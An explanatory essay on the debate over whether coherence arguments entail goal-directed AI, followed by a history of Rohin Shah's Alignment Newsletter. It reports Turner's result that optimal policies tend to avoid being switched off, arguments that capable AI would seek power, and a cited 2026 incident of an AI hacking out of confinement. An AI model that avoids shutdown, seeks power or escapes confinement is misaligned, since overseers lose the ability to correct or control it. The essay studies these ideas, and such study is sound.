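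Shah replied that Grace had misunderstood what he was arguing against. He agreed that if an agent already cares about fairly simple things, coherence can make it pursue them more consistently. He was disputing the earlier inference that a system cares about something because it is very intelligent. He questioned whether GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, cared about anything. Grace then suggested that there was a gradient pulling systems towards stronger goals, but probably not if they had no goals to begin with. AI Impacts, the research group that published her essay, likewise concluded in a summary that there is some pressure towards coherence if a system starts out at least minimally goal-directed.

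Part of the trouble was the word "imply". In everyday English it can mean "make more likely", but Shah meant it in the logical sense. Grace suggested "entail", which the title now uses.

I would be easy to overestimate how precise this agreement is, though.

A commenter compared utility to health points in video games. More points are always better in the game, and real people can be more or less healthy, but a surgeon who tried to build a liver with the most health points would be confused. We don't yet know what inside a real AI corresponds to a utility function.

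Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, asked what most reward functions would lead to. In a simple example, a robot is at a fork where the left path leads to one final state and the right path leads to any of three. If the four states have random rewards, the best one is on the right three times out of four, so a robot that plans far enough ahead will usually go right. Being switched off is like the left path, because it leaves fewer options. Turner proved more generally that the best policies for most reward functions tend to keep options open. He accepts that twitching is the best policy for some reward functions, but those functions are unusual.

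This argument is better than the one Shah attacked. It adds an assumption about which rewards an AI is likely to have. Turner conceded that developers don't pick rewards at random, although he didn't think this mattered much. His result also concerns rewards for states, while Shah's construction uses rewards for whole histories.

### Did anyone make the argument?

LessWrong users reviewed the post about a year after it came out. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, agreed with its central argument but thought it rebutted a claim Yudkowsky hadn't made. On Kosoy's reading, Yudkowsky meant that *if* an agent is goal-directed, it must maximize expected utility. A page Dai had found gives this reading some support. In it, Yudkowsky described how a powerful AI might escape the argument, and gave only a 75 per cent probability that an AI powerful enough to matter would have been under strong,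 general pressure to optimize. This suggests he didn't think a theorem guaranteed it.

Shah answered that it didn't really matter what Yudkowsky had meant, because people came away from his talks and essays believing the stronger claim. That seems a fair reason to write the post, though not a defence of every reading of Yudkowsky.

Kosoy also thought we would need goal-directed AI to defend us against goal-directed AI built by other people. Shah suggested that an AI could find plans for humans to carry out without seeking power itself, much as Google Maps finds routes. Kosoy replied that Google Maps works within a model of the world that people gave it, whereas a generally intelligent planner would build its own model and discover that power is useful. And if people follow plans they don't understand, it makes little difference whether they or the AI carry them out.

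Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem supports the coherence argument. If he is right, the argument fails at an earlier step than the one Shah objects to.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments in 2026 that Shah's objection missed how the argument works in practice. If training grades an AI on later outcomes, he argued, it will penalise strategies that run in circles and remove any strange preference for histories full of circular trades. He cited the July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and said that an AI with such preferences would have been too incoherent to hack its way out of confinement.

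Another commenter replied that this argument has two parts. The first is that the AI cares about outcomes, and the second is that a very capable AI that cares about outcomes will seek power. Shah's point was that the argument needs both, and Yudkowsky had just supplied the first by describing how developers train AI. The commenter thought this was a good reason and expected powerful AI to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But it is a prediction about developers, so people can dispute it or try to change what developers do.

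To show why the first part matters, the commenter imagined a class of teenagers with a pretend stock market. They don't care how much fake money they end up with, and only want the prices to show their favourite silly numbers. Anyone could easily profit from them, and they wouldn't mind. A third participant objected that these students would soon run out of money and leave the market to the consistent traders, and that "coherence arguments" had always included arguments about selection and competition. By then the dispute was partly about terminology. I think Shah is right about the logic, since all these pressures come from facts about training and markets, but those facts make goal-directed AI a good deal more likely.

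In his exchange with Kosoy, Shah said that when he wrote the sequence, he hadn't expected deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks by reward, to be enough for AGI. He now thought it was more likely to be enough, and this made him expect powerful AI systems to be goal-directed, although he still didn't think it was clear that deep reinforcement learning would produce goal-directed systems.

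## How did the newsletter work, and did Shah's writing help newcomers?

Shah spent about 15 hours on each issue of the newsletter while he was writing the Value Learning posts. *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019) explains how the newsletter began. At a CHAI seminar, someone suggested that the group take turns finding and sharing new papers. Shah already collected papers for himself, so he offered to do it for everybody, and he added short summaries to help his colleagues decide what to read. He tried this inside CHAI for almost two months. On 9 April 2018 he sent the first public issue to himself and one test recipient.

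Shah wrote the newsletter for technical researchers who wanted to know what was happening outside their own specialism. He knew it might also help newcomers learn the field without a mentor. At first he didn't expect this to matter much, but after a year he was less sure.

### How Shah put an issue together

Shah found papers and posts through blogs, Twitter, other newsletters and a site that recommends new research. He could usually decide in about five minutes whether to include something. In 2021 he said he looked for a new idea, decent evidence that it was true or useful, and some way an alignment researcher might use it. Many good papers never got in because by then there were too many subfields for him to follow.

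Shah put the items he thought most technical researchers should read at the top, as highlights. Even an excellent paper of practical tips for training on human feedback might not be highlighted, because many researchers don't do that kind of training. He sorted the other items by topic, with separate headings for alignment research and for progress in AI generally.

Each item had a summary and often an opinion. Shah limited the summary to what the paper's authors would agree with. He usually left out claims he thought were wrong, but if one was central to the paper, he kept it and normally objected in the opinion. He often let the authors check both the summary and the opinion.

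Every item went into a public spreadsheet, and a script turned the new rows into an email. Shah told readers to think of the spreadsheet as the main product and the newsletter as a weekly list of changes to it. Someone who came across an unfamiliar paper could search the spreadsheet for its title and read the summary first. Robert Miles recorded an audio version, the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*.

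### What was in issue 173

Shah opens issue 173, from July 2022, with two papers on DeepMind's language models. The first is about Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which beat the best previous results on 100 of 124 tests. Shah was most interested that DeepMind had trained models of different sizes on the same amount of text, so comparing them showed the effect of size alone. Larger models did much better on subjects such as medicine, but no better, or even worse, on maths and logical reasoning.

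The second paper is about Chinchilla, which has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but was trained on four times as much text. The computing power needed for training grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text, so training the two models took the same computing power, but Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests.

Shah gives the mathematics for readers who want it. Suppose that with computing power C, the best number of parameters grows as Cᵃ and the best amount of text as Cᵇ. The product of the two has to grow in line with C, so a + b = 1. Earlier researchers had estimated a at 0.74. On that estimate, a developer with ten times the computing power should build a model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much text. The new paper put a and b at about 0.5 each, so both should grow 3.2 times. In other words, developers had been building models too large for the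 amount of text they used. (The podcast's written notes call the older models "overtrained", which is backwards. The forum version has "undertrained".)

In his opinion on the paper, Shah writes that it means powerful AI will arrive sooner if you just extend recent progress, because developers can get more out of the same computers. But some forecasters start from the size of model they think powerful AI will need. Training a model of that size now seems to take more computing power than they had assumed, which would make their forecasts later if they changed nothing else. Shah doesn't think it's obvious what else they should change.

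The issue also covers a list of harms language models might cause, game-playing agents that learn by following an expert, and a model that looks things up in a huge store of text. It includes job advertisements and a careers guide by Charlie Rogers-Smith, which Shah recommends over his own because it is more detailed.

A newcomer who knew some machine learning could learn a good deal about AI progress from this, but much less about alignment. The list of harms leaves out alignment risks, and Shah sends readers to a different paper for those. He doesn't explain why people think AI could be catastrophic, because he assumed his readers knew the basic arguments.

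### How it grew and stopped

The newsletter's announcement brought in 139 subscribers before the second issue. In July 2018 the policy researcher Miles Brundage tweeted about his favourite newsletters, and Shah gained another 112. Most later growth came by word of mouth. The figures below are from the one-year retrospective and Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (2021).

| | April 2019 | April 2021 |
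|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
| Share opening a typical issue | Just over 50% | About 39% |
| Number opening a typical issue | About 450 | About 950 |
| Share clicking on a link | 10–15% | About 4% |

Two researchers, Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks, began contributing summaries in the newsletter's first year. But in the summer of 2019 Shah could manage only one issue every two weeks, so he advertised for more help. That September, CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) announced that everyone working on the newsletter could now be paid, that it had eight active summarisers, and that Georg Arndt had taken over as publisher. The newsletter became weekly again. By 2021, more than half of the contributors had stopped writing summaries, and Shah was again writing most of them.

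By then he wanted a different sort of newsletter. Many of his early summaries were what he calls advertisements, which give the problem and the result so that people can decide whether to read the paper. Later he wrote more explanations, which also cover the main idea behind the result, give examples, and define jargon. He sometimes gave a whole issue to one topic. He covered fewer papers and chose them partly by how well they fitted his own understanding of alignment. The explanations must have made individual papers easier for newcomers to understand, but Shah admitted that the newsletter was no longer as good an overview of the field.

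The newsletter had more than 2,600 subscribers in May 2022, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page, *Alignment Newsletter*. Shah hadn't sent them anything since January. In issue 172, that July, he apologised for the gap and said he had been busy and was a bit tired of writing the newsletter. He planned to resume, though perhaps not weekly. Issue 173 came out about two weeks later and ended with his usual invitation to send feedback.

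That issue seems to have been the last. LessWrong's index of issues, *Alignment Newsletter*, still listed nothing after it in November 2025. Shah had said in 2019 that if he ever decided to stop, he would keep going for another three months while he worked out what should happen to the newsletter, but he apparently never announced that he was stopping.

### Who was reading, and what did they learn?

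In the first year Shah spent 700 to 800 hours on the newsletter, including 300 to 400 that he wouldn't otherwise have spent reading and summarising papers. Those extra hours roughly equalled the time he had put into two research projects combined, one of them the work on learning human biases. His best guess was that the newsletter was worth it, because people in the field kept thanking him. But he didn't really know what they got out of it, and two years later he was no more certain.

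Shah was also puzzled about who his readers were. He thought safety and policy researchers would account for only 100 to 200 of the 889 subscribers, even if most of them had signed up. He looked up 25 subscribers at random. They included three students, three people interested in AI and its risks, and six researchers with no obvious interest in those risks. He had trouble finding any information about another five. One reader estimated that about a thousand effective altruists might be considering a career in the field, which would explain the number of subscribers. Shah would have guessed 100 to 200 such people, based on his own experience.

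Several newcomers replied to the one-year retrospective. A second-year college student looked up whatever they didn't understand in the summaries, and said this was giving them a useful base of knowledge. A self-described relative layperson didn't understand the papers deeply but found that the newsletter helped them keep an overall picture of the field in mind. A third reader understood little of the detail, and planned to go back through the archive if they took up the subject seriously in a few years.

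Shah had suggested, as one unlikely explanation for the newsletter's popularity, that people enjoyed feeling part of an elite who could follow the jargon. The student laughed and said this might be true of them for now. Shah also suggested that readers only thought they understood. He considered this unlikely too, but the replies don't rule it out, because people who wrongly think they understand something will also say they found it helpful.

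In 2021 Shah ran a survey and got 66 responses. On a scale from 1 ("useless") to 5 ("this is amazing"), respondents rated the newsletter 4.47 on average, the ordinary summaries 4.27, the opinions 3.95, and the single-topic issues 3.88. The benefit they mentioned most often was keeping up with the field. This is decent evidence that the newsletter did what Shah intended, but weak evidence about newcomers. Fewer than 3 per cent of subscribers answered, people already in the field were much more likely to answer, and anyone who had found the newsletter too difficult had probably stopped reading.

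In 2019, one reader asked for a summary of the most important papers and trends every year, or perhaps every quarter, and Shah liked the idea. Issue 84, in early 2020, was about his "AI Alignment 2018–19 Review", and in his talk that year he surveyed two years of conceptual progress. A newcomer probably needs such a survey more than a weekly list, because it is hard to judge a new paper's importance without knowing what came before it.

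### One person's opinions

Nearly everyone in the field read the newsletter, so Shah worried about information cascades. Researchers might believe something because he had written it, and then become too confident in it because everyone around them believed it too. He didn't think this was likely for any single idea, since the newsletter contained so many, but he thought it was more likely for ideas he kept repeating. His main example was his opposition to the way Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought about AI safety, though he noted that plenty of researchers still agreed with them.

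A reader told Shah not to worry, because he kept his opinions clearly separate from the summaries and people in the field were unusually alert to cascades. Shah answered that readers believe journalists uncritically, even though journalists are also separate from the people they write about. He agreed that the field's alertness helped but wasn't confident it was enough. The reader also suggested having two contributors give different opinions on the same paper.

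Shah avoided strong criticism in the public newsletter. He thought that talking to a paper's authors would improve his opinion of it about nine times in ten, so he kept his harsher comments for a private version that went only to CHAI. He accepted that this might sometimes give readers the wrong impression.

Shah could be very fair to people he disagreed with. In issue 171, he summarised a long debate between Yudkowsky and Ngo. Yudkowsky argued that any AI able to make world-changing plans would have to reason about consequences, and that training wouldn't control what those plans were for. Shah set out this argument step by step, then Ngo's objections and Yudkowsky's replies, before giving his own view. He agreed that this kind of reasoning was the frightening part, but thought there was a decent chance that developers would end up with an AI whose goals were good enough.

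Shah labelled his opinions, but his views also affected which papers he covered and which mistaken claims he left out of the summaries. An experienced researcher might notice what was missing, but a newcomer probably wouldn't. In 2021 Shah warned readers not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of people's work.

### What about the sequence?

The retrospectives and the survey are about the newsletter, so we can't use them to judge how well the Value Learning posts taught anyone. The Cambridge reading group shows that people soon wanted to study the subject together. Much of the later discussion was between people who already worked on alignment. Even some of them misread the post on coherence arguments, and a beginner would probably have found it harder to understand.

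Shah was fairly new to AI safety himself. When he wrote the newsletter's one-year retrospective, two months after finishing the sequence, he had been working on it for about a year and a half. He later recalled that everything probably still felt confusing around then, and that his views seemed to change wildly every couple of months. They settled soon afterwards. His inexperience may have helped him explain things to beginners, but it's also a reason for them to read his later work.

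### Does anything do the same job now?

In 2023, when one LessWrong user suggested that the site hire someone part-time to write a similar newsletter, another replied that very few people could do it well, because summarising papers was hard and having something interesting to say about them was harder.

Several newsletters now do part of the Alignment Newsletter's job. The best known is probably the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, which has published issues in each year from 2023 to 2026. It is for a broader audience, according to *[MLSN #9] Verifying large training runs*, an issue of the more technical ML Safety Newsletter, to which Hendrycks also contributed. The *AI Safety Newsletter* issue of 31 July 2025, for example, covered the Trump administration's plan for AI and a new OpenAI product, according to MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast AI Safety Newsletter*.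 Such coverage is useful to a newcomer, but it is mostly news.

The closest match to Shah's highlights is *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a monthly selection of papers. Reletter's directory page for it lists issues from autumn 2025 with a paper of the month and other research highlights. *AI Safety Papers*, another newsletter listed on Reletter, covers more of the new research and was still publishing in 2026.

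A reader could combine these, but would still lack Shah's searchable collection of summaries and opinions, built up over four years. Language models can now summarise a paper on request, but a researcher who reads widely and tells people what is worth their time is probably harder to replace. By 2021, Shah was finding that work too much for one person.
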